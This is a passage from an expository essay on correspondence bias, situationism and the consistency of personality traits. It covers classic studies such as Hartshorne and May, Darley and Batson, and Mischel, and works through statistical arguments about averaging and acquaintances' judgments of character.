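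People who mention situations more often may still infer too much about a writer's opinion from an assigned essay. In 1998 Incheol Choi and Richard Nisbett found that Korean and American students drew about equally strong conclusions from such essays. When readers first had to write an assigned essay themselves, the Koreans inferred much less about the other writer's opinion, while the Americans' judgments hardly changed, as Jones and Harris had found with their own students. The Koreans seem to have shared the bias but corrected it more readily once they had felt the pressure themselves.

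This fits Gilbert's account of a quick inference and a slower correction. *Individual Differences in Correspondence Bias* (Scopelliti, Min and colleagues, 2018) cites evidence that the quick inference occurs across cultures. Gilbert also held that correction takes effort, but another experiment Park and colleagues describe raises doubts about that. Participants from Hong Kong still allowed for the situation while doing other tasks, but those from the United States did not. Perhaps people who have practiced the correction all their lives can make it without much effort.

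Paying attention to situations doesn't make people impartial or lenient. In *Culture moderates the self-serving bias*, 195 Indian students gave more contextual causes for life events than 162 Canadian students did, but they also explained events more in their own favor. Park and colleagues asked Americans to judge wrongdoers such as a woman who stole her cousin's credit card. Participants blamed wrongdoers more when they thought the act showed what type of person the wrongdoer was. This link was about twice as strong among participants who saw themselves as independent of others as among those who saw themselves as closely tied to others. In a second sample, East Asian Americans assigned slightly more blame than European Americans (5.47 versus 5.24 on a seven-point scale). Citing the situation may therefore reduce blame more in one culture than in another.

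### How common the bias is

Most of the classic experiments used students, so Christopher Bauman and Linda Skitka looked for correspondence bias in the general population. According to Scopelliti and colleagues, Bauman and Skitka's 2010 study found it in a majority of American adults and across demographic groups. This means the bias isn't limited to undergraduates. It also means that some adults don't show it, which fits the wide spread of ratings among Jones and Harris's readers.

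Any estimate of how many people show correspondence bias depends on how large an inference has to be to count as bias. An assigned essay can justify a small inference about the writer's views, so the estimate will be too high if it counts every reader who draws any conclusion as biased.

Scopelliti and colleagues developed a questionnaire that measures how much a person neglects the situation. It draws on four kinds of experiment, about attitudes, ability, emotions and morality. Scores were consistent across its questions and distinct from measures of intelligence. They also predicted who would blame people for harmful accidents, believe coerced confessions, and make too little allowance for the difficulty of a job when rating performance. The link to judgments of confessions suggests that the bias is not confined to essay experiments. However, the questionnaire shows only that some people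 neglect situations more than others, and the average error could still be small.

### Fear of embarrassment as a cause

John Sabini, Michael Siepmann and Julia Stein objected in 2001 to the way social psychologists separate situations from persons, because a situation usually affects what people do through something they want or fear. The experimenter in Milgram's study didn't force anyone to press a switch. If participants obeyed because defying him to his face would have been embarrassing, their fear of embarrassment caused their behavior as much as his instructions did. On this view, people who underestimate obedience may have a good sense of how much persons matter compared with situations, but underestimate how far others will go to avoid an awkward scene.

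Walker and colleagues note that one can redescribe the pressure of an experiment as a disposition, such as a need to please the experimenter. Relabeling it this way doesn't change what their equation predicts. The museum attendant adds 1.5 to *s*, the pressure to donate, presumably because visitors don't want to look stingy. If one instead calls this a disposition that the attendant activates, and adds the 1.5 to every visitor's *d*, the sum is the same, so the chance of a donation is still 92%.

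The label doesn't make a mistaken judgment of character correct, though. Gilbert and Malone define the bias as concerning dispositions unique to a person. If nearly everyone dreads making a scene, that dread doesn't distinguish the man who obeyed from the people judging him, and they would still be wrong to conclude that he is unusually cruel. Scopelliti and colleagues describe a 1974 study by Arthur Miller and colleagues in which observers who had just read about the power of Milgram's situation still attributed undesirable traits to participants who had gone up to the highest voltage.

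Some of Milgram's participants refused to obey, so obedience was some evidence about character, though weak. The observers were wrong only if they inferred too much from it or inferred the wrong trait. People differ in how much they fear embarrassment, so an observer who thought an obedient participant more timid than most might have been right, even if it was wrong to think him more cruel.

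## Whether behavior is consistent enough to support trait judgments

An observer who calls one of Milgram's obedient participants timid is implying that the man acts timidly in other situations too. A timid man should also eat the wrong order in a restaurant rather than send it back, and put up with a neighbor's loud music. If people who avoid confrontation in one situation were no more likely than anyone else to avoid it in another, there would be no trait of timidity, and the observer would be wrong however carefully he allowed for the situation. Psychologists began measuring this kind of consistency in the 1920s, and for about fifty years the results seemed to be evidence against traits.

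### Honest on one test, dishonest on the next

In tests published in 1928, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to lie, cheat and steal when, as far as the children knew, nobody would find out. In one test, children marked their own papers from an answer key after the researchers had secretly copied the original answers. In others, they could peek during a game they were supposed to play with their eyes shut, or keep coins that belonged to a puzzle.

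Hartshorne and May found an average correlation of about .23 between different kinds of honesty test. Of 100 children who were more honest than most on one kind, about 57 would be more honest than most on another. Children who copied from an answer key tended to do it again on a similar test months later, but their copying was a poor predictor of whether they would take coins. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is a collection of habits tied to particular situations.

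A small modern experiment had a similar result. Leisge, Kaczmarek and Schaefer (2024), in *How often do you cheat?*, paid 63 students according to how well they said they had done on three tasks: spotting differences between pictures, throwing balls into a bucket, and holding a chin-up. The researchers could detect exaggeration because some of the picture pairs were identical and a hidden camera recorded the other two tasks. Eight students were honest every time, ten exaggerated every time, and the other 45 did some of each. So 18 students were consistent, compared with about 16 expected by chance if cheating on one task were unrelated to cheating on the others. Scores on a questionnaire about honesty and humility didn't significantly predict cheating.

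Leisge and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the extent of dishonesty was stable. Their evidence is weak because it comes from a test that failed to show more than a small amount of variation within each person, and a test can miss real variation. Some of the "dishonest" students may also have miscounted, because one extra ball was enough to put them in that group.

Walter Mischel argued in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) that such results were typical of personality in general. He reviewed studies that compared questionnaires with behavior, or behavior in one situation with behavior in another, and found correlations that rarely exceeded about .30. He thought the idea of traits as broad dispositions was untenable, except possibly for intelligence. Newer studies often produce correlations of about this size. In *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading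 of Honesty*, people who more often followed a rule that cost them money reported lower die rolls about a week later (r = −.29). Honest people also roll high numbers sometimes, so the true link with cheating is probably somewhat stronger.

Mischel's critics replied that his review was short and relied heavily on laboratory studies. He later said that psychologists had misread him as denying that personality exists. He went on to look for consistency in conditional traits, which are stable tendencies to behave a certain way in a certain kind of situation.

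### The seminarians

In 1973, John Darley and Daniel Batson ran the experiment that philosophers cite most often in this debate. They asked 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk. They told some students that they had time to spare, others that they were due right away, and others that they were already late. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

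| What the experimenters told the students | Share who offered help |
|---|---|
| They had a few minutes to spare | 63% |
| They were due right away | 45% |
| They were late | 10% |

Some of the students were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveler stops to help an injured man whom a priest has passed by. About 53% of them helped, compared with 29% of those preparing a talk about jobs, but with only 40 students a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The experiment is too small to show whether the parable made a difference, so *The Good Samaritan Parable Revisited* slightly overstates the result when it says the first group was no more inclined to help than the second.

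Nine out of ten late students stepped past the man or did much the same, so the act was very weak evidence that a student was more callous than his classmates. Someone who saw only one student do it would probably still have thought that student callous.

### Harman and Doris

Around 2000, the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used these experiments to argue against the ordinary idea of character, a position called situationism. According to Peels (2023), in *Vice Explanations for Conspiracism, Fundamentalism, and Extremism*, Harman claims that there are no character traits as people ordinarily conceive of them. Doris makes the more moderate claim that there are no *robust* traits, meaning ones that show themselves across a wide range of relevant situations.

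Doris argues that most people's behavior does not come from robust traits. If it did, careful observation would reveal a great deal of consistency, but it reveals low correlations and large effects from trivial causes, such as being a few minutes late. He accepts that people have narrower traits, such as honesty when marking their own tests.

Harman adds an explanation of why nearly everyone believes in character anyway. If people commit the fundamental attribution error, they would see character in behavior even if there were none, so their confidence isn't evidence that character exists. This explanation depends on how strong the error is. If observers of assigned essays are mostly reasoning well, as Walker and colleagues argue, Harman's explanation fails, though he can still cite the low correlations.

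Some of the evidence that trivial circumstances affect behavior is shaky. In Alice Isen and Paula Levin's 1972 experiment, 14 of 16 people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with 1 of 25 who had found nothing. Later attempts to repeat this had mixed results. Peels notes that Mark Alfano, who had once defended situationism, withdrew his earlier arguments after other psychological findings failed to replicate. But the finding that bystanders affect whether people help has held up well. By Peels's figures, 75% to 85% of people help someone in need when they are alone, but only 10% to 31% do when others stand by and do nothing.

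Philosophers who defend character mostly accept results like these but deny that they rule it out. One reply is that virtue is rare. Runyan and Steinke (2015), in *Virtues, ecological momentary assessment/intervention and smartphone technology*, point out that the results for the late seminarians show at most that 90% of them lacked a certain virtue. To find out whether anyone has it, researchers would have to study people with a record of exceptional conduct, such as those who hid Jews in Nazi Germany. Peels goes further and attributes a robust virtue to the 10% to 31% who help in front of passive bystanders. This doesn't follow, because these people helped once, and one act, good or bad, can't show whether someone has a robust trait. The rarity of virtue also doesn't help defend everyday judgments, because if few people are truly compassionate, many of those whom their friends call compassionate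 are not.

A better reply is that traits come in degrees. Darley and Batson tested each student only once, so they couldn't observe whether anyone was consistent. Suppose that 10% of seminarians stop for a stranger no matter how late they are, 35% stop unless they are late, 18% stop only when they have time to spare, and 37% never stop. These students would produce exactly the percentages in the table, but their ranking by compassion would be perfectly consistent, because no student would ever help in a situation where a more compassionate one walked past. A strong effect of the situation is therefore compatible with large, stable differences between people, which are what everyday trait words mostly describe. This reply doesn't answer Hartshorne and May, who tested the same children repeatedly and found that their ranking kept changing.

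Vices may also require less consistency than virtues. Peels, following Quassim Cassam, observes that anyone would still call a man cruel if he tortured only 40% of the prisoners he could. But a person who is honest only 40% of the time is not an honest person. Rudeness seems closer to cruelty in this respect, since a cashier who insults one customer in five is rude even though she is civil most of the time.

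Aristotelians object to counting acts at all. According to *Character Virtues*, they hold that virtue includes a person's reasons and feelings as well as actions. A seminarian who hurried past may have been worried about the people waiting for him. Darley and Batson suggested that some of the students felt torn between two obligations rather than being callous. This objection may well defend virtue against the experiment's results, but it makes virtue harder for other people to judge, because they see the act and have to guess at the reasons.

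### What averaging does

In reply to Mischel, Seymour Epstein argued in 1979 that a single act is like a single exam question. Luck, mood and the particular occasion affect it so much that two single acts would correlate weakly even if people had strong traits. When he had students keep daily records of their feelings and behavior, one day's records predicted another's poorly, but averages over many days predicted averages over many other days well, with correlations often above .80.

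The arithmetic follows from a simple model, which *How many days are needed?* sets out for measurements of physical activity. Each observation *X* is the sum of the person's true level *T* and a random deviation *e*:

*X* = *T* + *e*

The correlation between two single observations of the same people is then the share of all the variation that comes from lasting differences between them:

*r* = var(*T*) / [var(*T*) + var(*e*)]

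Suppose the variance of true levels, var(*T*), is 1 and the variance of single acts' deviations from them, var(*e*), is 4. The correlation between single acts is then 1/5, or .20. Averaging 25 acts leaves the variance of true levels at 1 but divides the variance of the deviations by 25, from 4 to 0.16. The correlation between two such averages is therefore 1/1.16, or about .86. In general, if single acts correlate at *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the correlation between averages of *k* acts as *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). The same formula gives the reliability of several friends' combined ratings.

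| Acts in each average | Single acts correlate .10 | Single acts correlate .20 | Single acts correlate .30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .10 | .20 | .30 |
| 5 | .36 | .56 | .68 |
| 10 | .53 | .71 | .81 |
| 25 | .74 | .86 | .91 |
| 50 | .85 | .93 | .96 |

By this formula, if single tests in Hartshorne and May's own data correlate .23, averages of nine tests should correlate about .73. The children did differ in overall honesty, but no single test could reveal much about how honest a child was.

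*Profiling nursing students' dishonest behaviour* also found a stronger correlation after averaging. It compared 446 students' dishonesty in the classroom with their dishonesty in clinical work. Most correlations between one kind of classroom dishonesty and one kind of clinical dishonesty were below .30. When the researchers averaged all the kinds in each setting, the correlation was .39. The gain is smaller than one might expect from the formula, probably because classrooms and clinics offer different temptations.

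The formula holds only if each person's true level and the conditions stay the same while the observations accumulate. The random deviations must average zero, vary equally for everyone, and be unrelated to the true levels and to one another. All the acts must also reflect the trait equally well.

Real observations often violate these assumptions. Suppose a customer watches a cashier serve 25 people on the Saturday before Christmas. The same long line affects all 25 sales, so averaging them doesn't cancel out its effect, and he gets a very precise measure only of how she behaves when the line is long. Mischel and Philip Peake raised a related objection to Epstein in 1982. They argued that averaging the same behavior over many days shows that people are stable over time, which nobody had denied, but not that someone who is punctual for lectures also keeps a tidy desk.

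Averaging also can't make a single act very predictable. In the example with a correlation of .20, someone who knows a person's average over 25 acts can predict the next act with a correlation of about .42. Knowing the person's true level exactly would raise this only to .45. Mischel was right about single acts, and Epstein's argument doesn't contradict him. It shows that we should expect low correlations between single acts even if people differ in lasting ways.

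### Situations on the same scale

Social psychologists rarely reported the effects of situations as correlations, so nobody could compare them with the effects of traits. Mischel's readers often assumed anyway that if traits explained so little, situations must explain the rest. In 1983 Funder and Ozer made the comparison possible by converting the results of several famous experiments into correlations.

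| Feature of the situation | Behavior | Size of the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for telling a small lie | Coming to believe the lie | .36 |
| Number of bystanders | Helping in an emergency | .38 |
| Hurry | Helping the man in the doorway | .39 |
| Nearness of the experimenter | Obeying Milgram's orders | .36 |
| Isolation of the victim | Obeying Milgram's orders | .42 |

The experiments that had persuaded many psychologists of the power of situations produced correlations only slightly above the ceiling Mischel had given for correlations between traits and behavior. Dismissing a correlation of .30 or .40 as trivial would therefore mean dismissing Milgram's results as well. Funder and Ozer thought the effects of both traits and situations were important.

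These conversions are less exact than they look, because an experimenter chooses how strong to make the situation. Across all 40 seminarians, the correlation between hurry and whether a student helped is about −.37. Comparing only the most and least hurried groups strengthens it to about −.55. More extreme situations would strengthen it further, and varying lateness by only thirty seconds might produce no detectable effect.

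Each figure in the table also describes only one feature of a situation. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) combined data from 21 versions of Milgram's experiment. Of the 740 participants, 43.6% went up to the maximum voltage. Eight features affected how many did so, including how directive the experimenter was and whether other people urged the participant to disobey. Together, these features presumably predict obedience better than any one of them does. The same is true of traits, since a person's timidity, kindness and respect for science might each make some difference. Funder and Ozer's comparison refutes the claim that the famous situations matter far more than personality, but it can't show which has more influence overall.

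### Wide variation, steady averages

William Fleeson used experience sampling to look for consistent behavior outside the laboratory. Participants carried a device that prompted them several times a day, for days or weeks, to describe how they had acted in the previous half hour, such as how talkative or hardworking they had been. Fleeson could then compare the variation in each person's behavior with the differences between people.

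*How Stable, Really?* describes the results that Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher pooled from a number of such studies. The typical person's behavior ranged over most levels of most traits, and behavior varied more within one person than between people. Yet a person's score on an ordinary trait questionnaire predicted their average behavior.

*Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites figures of .18 to .33 across the Big Five for the share of variation in momentary behavior and feeling that comes from differences between people. In the simple model above, this share is also the expected correlation between two randomly chosen moments in people's lives, so Fleeson's method yields roughly the correlations that discouraged Mischel. By the Spearman–Brown formula, though, averages over 50 moments should correlate between .92 and .96.

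Observed averages are about that steady. In *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?*, people's average experiences in one week correlated at .93 to .96 with their averages in the next. These older adults differed from one another more than Fleeson's participants did. Differences between people accounted for 54% to 67% of the variation in their trait-related experiences. Their behavior, which is all an observer sees, was less consistent, with differences between people accounting for 31% to 55% of the variation.

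Fleeson therefore describes a trait as a distribution of behavior, with a fairly stable average and a wide spread around it. Suppose one woman is more outgoing on average than 84% of people, and another is more outgoing than only 16%. If a quarter of the variation in behavior lies between people, the quieter woman will act more outgoing than the other about one time in five when each is observed at a random moment. A stranger who met them at such moments would misjudge which woman is more outgoing. Their friends probably wouldn't, because they have seen each woman many more times.

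One weakness of experience sampling is that people usually report on themselves. A woman who thinks of herself as outgoing may describe an ordinary lunch as more sociable than someone else would, and this habit would make her averages look steadier than her behavior is. If she also spends every week among the same colleagues and relatives, some of the steadiness comes from their presence rather than her character.

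### Where people overestimate consistency

If single acts correlate weakly and averages strongly, the accuracy of everyday trait judgments depends largely on whether ordinary people know the difference. Ziva Kunda and Richard Nisbett tested this in 1986 by asking people questions like this: if one woman behaves more honestly than another on one occasion, how likely is she to do so again on the next?

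Kunda and Nisbett asked participants how likely it was that a person who showed more of a trait than someone else on one occasion would do so again on the next. An answer of 50% would mean that one occasion is no guide to the next. If single acts correlate at .20, the right answer is about 56%. Participants gave answers close to 80%, which implies a correlation of about .80. Their answers were only slightly higher for averages over many occasions. The correct answer for averages of 25 acts was 83%, so people were roughly right about long records but wrongly thought a single act was almost as informative.

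Participants did much better with abilities. Asked about things like spelling tests and basketball scores, they gave more realistic estimates for single performances and recognized that totals are more consistent. Kunda and Nisbett argued that people judge abilities better because they can count them in units. Someone records every miss, so a basketball fan knows that a good player misses plenty of shots. Nobody keeps such a record of friendliness, and it isn't clear what would count as one friendly act. A man whose friend is cold to him one evening can therefore easily forget it or decide that the friend was tired.

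This result explains how people can be accurate about those they know and still misjudge strangers. It also shows that people can make this error even when they take the situation into account. A customer who knows that the shop was empty and the manager was away could correctly conclude that nothing forced the cashier to be curt, but still be far too confident that she will be curt tomorrow.

People also seem to overestimate how stable traits are over a lifetime. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much different characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90. The participants thought the Big Five changed less than almost everything else. Data from 166,971 people in four countries showed that average levels of these traits change about as much with age as life satisfaction, health and income do, and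 often more. This is a different question from Kunda and Nisbett's, since everyone could become more conscientious with age while their ranking stayed the same, but it does mean that an old record of someone's behavior can mislead.

### One act and a long record

The same model shows how far an observer should revise an opinion of someone. Suppose customers rate cashiers' friendliness from 0 to 100, the average rating is 50, and ratings of the same cashier in different encounters correlate .20. A customer who would rate one encounter at 20 should move his estimate of the cashier's usual friendliness only a fifth of the way from 50 toward 20, to 44. If he had met her on 25 comparable occasions and his ratings averaged 20, he should move 86% of the way, to about 24. This is Cronbach's advice to judges to keep their ratings moderate, with the amount of moderation depending on how much they have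 seen.

Even an estimate of 44 assumes the encounter was ordinary. If the manager was timing her and most cashiers would have been just as curt, the customer should stay closer to 50. An unusual act can justify a larger revision. Few people ever torture a prisoner, so someone who does it even once, with nobody forcing him, differs from nearly everyone. The low correlations come mostly from everyday behavior, where people differ by small amounts and everyone has good and bad days.

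A long record of behavior justifies more confidence in a trait judgment, though an employer who hires someone with years of reliable work should still expect them to be late some mornings. The record also has to cover the kinds of situation the employer cares about. Ten years of punctual arrivals at a shop are excellent evidence that someone will be punctual there in the eleventh year, but much weaker evidence that they will pay back a loan.

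## Whether acquaintances track the person or the person's usual settings

A colleague who has watched someone arrive on time for ten years has seen a lot of that person's behavior, but only at work. Most acquaintances also see a person in only a few settings. A husband mostly sees his wife at home and with their friends, while her boss mostly sees how she acts at work when the boss is present. Perhaps acquaintances accurately describe how someone acts in these familiar settings but wrongly attribute all of it to the person's character. If so, this could reconcile the evidence that acquaintances judge well with the evidence that people overlook situations.

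### Clergymen and criminals

Ross and Nisbett argued in *The Person and the Situation* (1991) that people in daily life keep encountering the same situations, unlike in an experiment, where different people can be put in the same one. In one of their examples, clergymen and criminals rarely face the same temptations. A clergyman works among people who expect him to be kind and would talk if he weren't. A parishioner who predicts that he will be kind next Sunday will almost certainly be right, even if nearly anyone in his job would be just as kind.

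Suppose, as an extreme case, that all cashiers have the same character, but those at quiet counters smile at 70% of customers and those at busy counters at only 30%. Regular customers would agree about which cashiers were friendly. Their ratings would predict next month's smiles and probably the number of complaints. The cashiers' self-ratings might match too, since each knows roughly how often she smiles. The customers would pass all of Funder's tests of accuracy, though there would be no differences in character for them to detect. If the manager then made the cashiers swap counters, the customers would expect more smiles from the cashiers who now smiled less.

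Real cashiers differ, and Ross and Nisbett didn't deny that people have lasting individual qualities. The example shows only that agreement and successful prediction can't establish how much of someone's behavior comes from character. To find that out, researchers have to compare observations of the same person in different settings.

### Knowing how someone treats you

William Swann argued in 1984 that psychologists should ask what a judgment is for before calling it inaccurate. He distinguished global accuracy, which covers all settings and companions, from circumscribed accuracy, which covers only how someone behaves with the judge or in a limited range of settings. Dana's unusually high rating of Ana's kindness may be accurate in the circumscribed sense, which is all Dana needs when deciding whether to ask Ana for a favor.

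Swann also thought that people make one another predictable by settling, mostly without discussing it, on who each of them will be in the relationship and then acting accordingly. An experiment published in 1977 by Mark Snyder, Elizabeth Tanke and Ellen Berscheid shows how a judge can contribute to this. Men talked by telephone to women they had never met, after seeing a photograph that supposedly showed the woman on the line but had been chosen without regard to her looks. Listeners who heard only the women's half of the conversations found them warmer and more sociable when the man believed he was talking to an attractive woman. A man who came away thinking the woman was friendly was right about how she behaved on the call, but he had partly caused that behavior.

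Circumscribed accuracy, meaning accuracy limited to the settings in which the judge knows the person, is less useful to someone who gets the judgment secondhand. A reference letter describes to a new employer how an applicant behaved with the old employer, but the writer usually doesn't mention that limit.

### Judges who have never compared notes

In 1995, Funder, David Kolar and Melinda Blackman tested whether acquaintances know only how a person behaves in the setting they share. They collected descriptions of college students from people who knew them in different settings, including parents, friends from home and friends from college. If acquaintances' knowledge were that limited, parents and college friends should hardly have agreed about a student. Judges from different settings agreed less than judges from the same setting, but still well beyond chance, even though parents and college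 friends usually have little opportunity to discuss the student with each other.

This is the best evidence against the strong version of the argument from settings, which holds that acquaintances know nothing about a person that carries over to other settings. It isn't conclusive, because the student may have told both groups the same story about himself. The two settings are also similar, since both at his parents' home and in his dormitory he is among people who like him and cannot fire him.

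Research on children gives a better idea of how closely informants agree, because psychologists routinely ask parents and teachers about the same child's problems. *German Parents and Educators of Two to Four-Year-Old Children as Informants* reports the averages that Thomas Achenbach and colleagues found in 119 studies. Ratings correlated .60 when two people had similar roles, such as two parents or two teachers, and .28 when their roles differed.

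A simple model turns these figures into a rough estimate of what carries over. Suppose that each rating is the sum of the child's general tendency *G*, a tendency *C* that the child shows only in that setting, and the rater's own error *e*. If the three are unrelated and the ratings have a variance of 1, then

*r* (same setting) = var(*G*) + var(*C*) = .60

*r* (different settings) = var(*G*) = .28

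So var(*C*) is .32, and the teacher shares a little under half of what two parents agree about. The true share may be higher, because parents who talk to each other about their child can form a shared opinion that has little to do with the setting. It may also be lower, because parents also talk to teachers, which can bring the teacher's opinion closer to theirs.

In *Conceptual, methodological, and measurement factors that disqualify use of measurement invariance techniques*, De Los Reyes, Tyrell and colleagues (2022) cite a later analysis of 341 studies that also arrived at .28. They describe two rival explanations for this low figure. According to the depression-distortion hypothesis, a parent in low spirits notices and remembers more of a child's bad behavior, so the disagreement comes from the parent. According to situational specificity, children behave differently at home and at school.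 They argue that the evidence of the past fifteen years favors real differences in behavior. But even two people in similar roles fall well short of perfect agreement, so raters must also contribute to the disagreement.

*Whose School Is Safe?* derives a stricter test from the second explanation. If the setting causes the disagreement, each person should be best at predicting behavior in the setting they see. A teacher could then be right about a pupil and still contradict the parents. *Cross-Informant Agreement and Discrepancies in ADHD Assessment During Adolescence* makes the similar point that a teacher's ratings may hold up against outside evidence while agreeing only modestly with a parent's. *Behavioral Inhibition and Social Competence* uses Funder's accuracy model to suggest why the two ratings may differ. Adults notice a child's wariness when it interferes with what the child has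 to do in front of them, so a teacher who runs lively group discussions may see a problem that never comes up at home.

Problem behavior in children may be a poor guide to adult personality. In a study closer to the question, *The impostor phenomenon in the eye of knowledgeable others*, people's mothers and friends described them on many characteristics. The two descriptions of each person correlated at .45. Much of that came from a shared idea of what people in general are like, on which mothers and friends agreed almost perfectly (.98). Their agreement about how the person differed from the average was only .20. Both agreed slightly more with the person's own description (.29 for mothers and .23 for friends), and combining their descriptions raised the figure to .33.

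So a mother and a friend recognize a few of the same peculiarities. The study had no pairs of judges from the same setting, so it can't show whether its judges disagreed because they saw different behavior or because they interpreted the same behavior differently.

In *Sophisticated Statistics Cannot Compensate for Method Effects If Quantifiable Structure Is Compromised*, people and those who knew them rated their personalities at work and outside it, and the average ratings were similar in both settings. Similar averages don't show that settings hardly matter, because individual differences between settings can cancel out. If half the staff are livelier at work and the other half are livelier at home by the same amount, the two averages will match even though everyone behaves differently in the two places.

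### The boy who fights when teased

Mischel and Yuichi Shoda thought that much of this variation from one setting to another is part of the person's personality. A boy may be aggressive with other children and meek with adults week after week. This steady pattern is a conditional trait, and someone who knows about it knows him better than someone who calls him "fairly aggressive."

Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright looked for such tendencies at a summer camp for children with behavior problems. Over six weeks, observers recorded how each child reacted to five kinds of event, for an average of more than 150 hours per child. The researchers then compared each child's reaction with the other children's reactions to the same kind of event. Nearly every child is more aggressive when teased than when praised, so a rise in aggression after teasing alone doesn't distinguish one child from another.

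Two invented boys show what the comparison can reveal. The figures are standard deviations above or below the average camper in the same situation.

| Event | Leo's aggression | Max's aggression |
|---|---|---|
| Another child teases him | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Another child approaches him in a friendly way | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| An adult praises him | −0.5 | 0 |
| An adult warns him | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| An adult punishes him | −0.5 | +0.5 |

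Both boys average 0, so they would look equally aggressive on an ordinary questionnaire. A counselor who saw them only with other children would call Leo the aggressive one, while a counselor who saw them only with adults would pick Max. Both counselors would be right about what they saw, and parents and teachers might disagree for the same reason.

To test whether the children's patterns lasted, the researchers worked out each child's pattern twice, from separate sets of occasions. For verbal aggression, the two patterns were moderately similar on average, and much more similar than chance would produce. The similarity was weaker for some other behaviors. These were troubled children living in close quarters, and adults at work probably give observers fewer outbursts to compare. Still, the study is good evidence that some of the inconsistency Hartshorne and May found discouraging may follow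 a stable pattern in each person.

Conditional traits help explain acquaintances' accuracy only if ordinary people notice them. Lara Kammrath, Rodolfo Mendoza-Denton and Mischel reported in 2005 that they do. Participants expected people with different traits to vary their behavior across situations in different ways. They also formed different impressions of people whose behavior was the same on average but varied differently across situations. Someone who is warm to superiors and cold to subordinates might be as warm on average as someone who does the reverse, but few people would describe both with the same word. Everyday language has names for some of these patterns, such as "bully" and "flatterer."

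The researchers in such a study tell participants how the person acts in each situation, which is information most acquaintances lack. The flatterer's boss, for example, sees only the warmth. So people may be capable of thinking in conditional traits but seldom have the evidence to do so.

People also vary in how readily they generalize. Gill and Andreychik describe work by Chi-yue Chiu, Ying-yi Hong and Carol Dweck in which people who thought character was fixed were more likely to expect behavior in one setting to predict behavior in another. Other researchers found that believing in traits and believing in the importance of context are separate, so one person can hold both beliefs, as anyone who thinks in terms of conditional traits must.

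### Who chose the setting?

Someone defending acquaintances' judgments might reply that people usually choose their settings. If the clergyman took his job because he is kind, then a parishioner who infers kindness from his behavior at work is right, and the job is part of the evidence. In *Situation Change*, Rauthmann and Sherman (2016) cite the principle from personality development that people seek out situations that suit their personalities, and that those situations then strengthen the traits that led people to them.

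In a 2012 study of young German men, who could do either military or civilian service, Joshua Jackson and colleagues found that those who chose the military were less agreeable on average even while at school. After training, they were also less agreeable than comparable men who had done civilian service, and the difference remained years later. In a case like this, it makes little sense to ask how much of a man's behavior comes from him and how much from the army.

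People also interpret the settings they are in. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* separates the situations people encounter from how they see them. It cites an earlier study in which more neurotic participants saw more threat in the same ambiguous pictures. In its own laboratory study, 189 people joined six weekly online group discussions with a standard format. Although the situation was nearly the same for everyone, people's behavior and feelings varied with how they perceived it. The same was true of 1,596 people reporting on their daily lives, though some of these links were stronger, weaker or reversed depending on where people were, what they were doing and who was with them. The participants reported their perceptions and their behavior at the same time, so a bad mood could have affected both. But if an anxious man finds threats at work, at home and on vacation,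 changing his job will change his behavior less than Ross and Nisbett's argument implies.

The reply has limits, because people choose settings for reasons that have little to do with most of the behavior that follows. A man may become the night manager of a convenience store because he has classes during the day. His customers conclude that he distrusts strangers, but his choice of job is evidence only that he wants a degree. Many people also have little choice. The cashier may have taken the only job on offer, and her manager decides which counter she works at. The reply is therefore strongest for people with plenty of options and for traits that plausibly led to the choice.

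### Compassion toward whom

The philosopher Evan Westra defends ordinary judgments of moral character while accepting that they depend on settings. His main opponent, Christian Miller, relies on much the same kind of experiment as Harman and Doris but concludes that most people have stable moral traits that are neither virtues nor vices. A typical person will reliably help in some circumstances and reliably fail to help in others. If so, most people are neither compassionate nor callous, and most judgments that someone is one or the other are false.

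Westra's first answer is that people who know someone agree to some extent about that person's moral traits, both with one another and with the person. He would not expect this much agreement if the judgments were mostly false, so he infers that these people are detecting something real. This argument works only if the judges know the person from different settings, because people who share a setting may agree by responding to the setting itself. The customers who rated the identical cashiers also agreed, but they were responding to the length of the line.

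Westra's second argument is better. The experiments mostly measure how people treat strangers, such as a man slumped in a doorway. Westra suggests that when people call a friend compassionate, they usually mean that he is good to his friends, family and colleagues. The seminarian who hurried past the man may have sat up all night with a sick roommate, who could be right to call him compassionate.

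If Westra is correct, many everyday judgments of character are true because people mean less by them than philosophers thought, but a listener also learns less from them. When a nursing home manager hires someone because her friends call her compassionate, the manager wants to know how she will treat people who are not her friends. Westra accepts that ordinary moral judgment is parochial in this way, though that may not matter much to someone choosing a friend.

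### Moving people to new roles

The cashiers who swapped counters suggest a direct test of how behavior, and acquaintances' predictions, change when someone else changes a person's role. Seymour Lieberman came close to testing the effect on behavior in a factory in the 1950s. He surveyed the workers before 23 of them became foremen and 35 became union stewards. About a year later, the new foremen had become more favorable to management and the new stewards more favorable to the union. When a recession sent some of the foremen back to the shop floor, they mostly returned to their old opinions. A workmate who had attributed a foreman's loyalty to the company to his character would have been wrong. But opinions about management closely follow a man's interests, and kindness or punctuality might not change so easily with a promotion. Lieberman also measured only the men's own opinions, not how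 well anyone else knew them.

A fuller study could follow several hundred employees of a large firm willing to assign jobs by lottery. Some would stay where they were, and others would move, say, from a quiet stockroom to a complaints desk. Beforehand, colleagues and friends from outside work would rate each employee's patience and predict how patient they would be in each job. Observers who had never met the employees would then record how they behaved.

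If colleagues know only the setting, their ratings should predict the behavior of people who stay in it but not of people who move. If they know a broad trait, the ratings should predict behavior about equally well in both groups. If traits are conditional, the general ratings would do poorly for people who moved, but predictions for the particular job might do well, because a colleague may know that someone is patient until a customer shouts.

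The friends from outside work would provide a useful check because they have never seen the employee in the stockroom, so they can't simply be describing how the stockroom makes people behave. Moving some employees back after a year would also show whether any change persisted, as it apparently did with the German recruits, or depended on the job they were in.

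## How people use character to judge whether someone is still the same person

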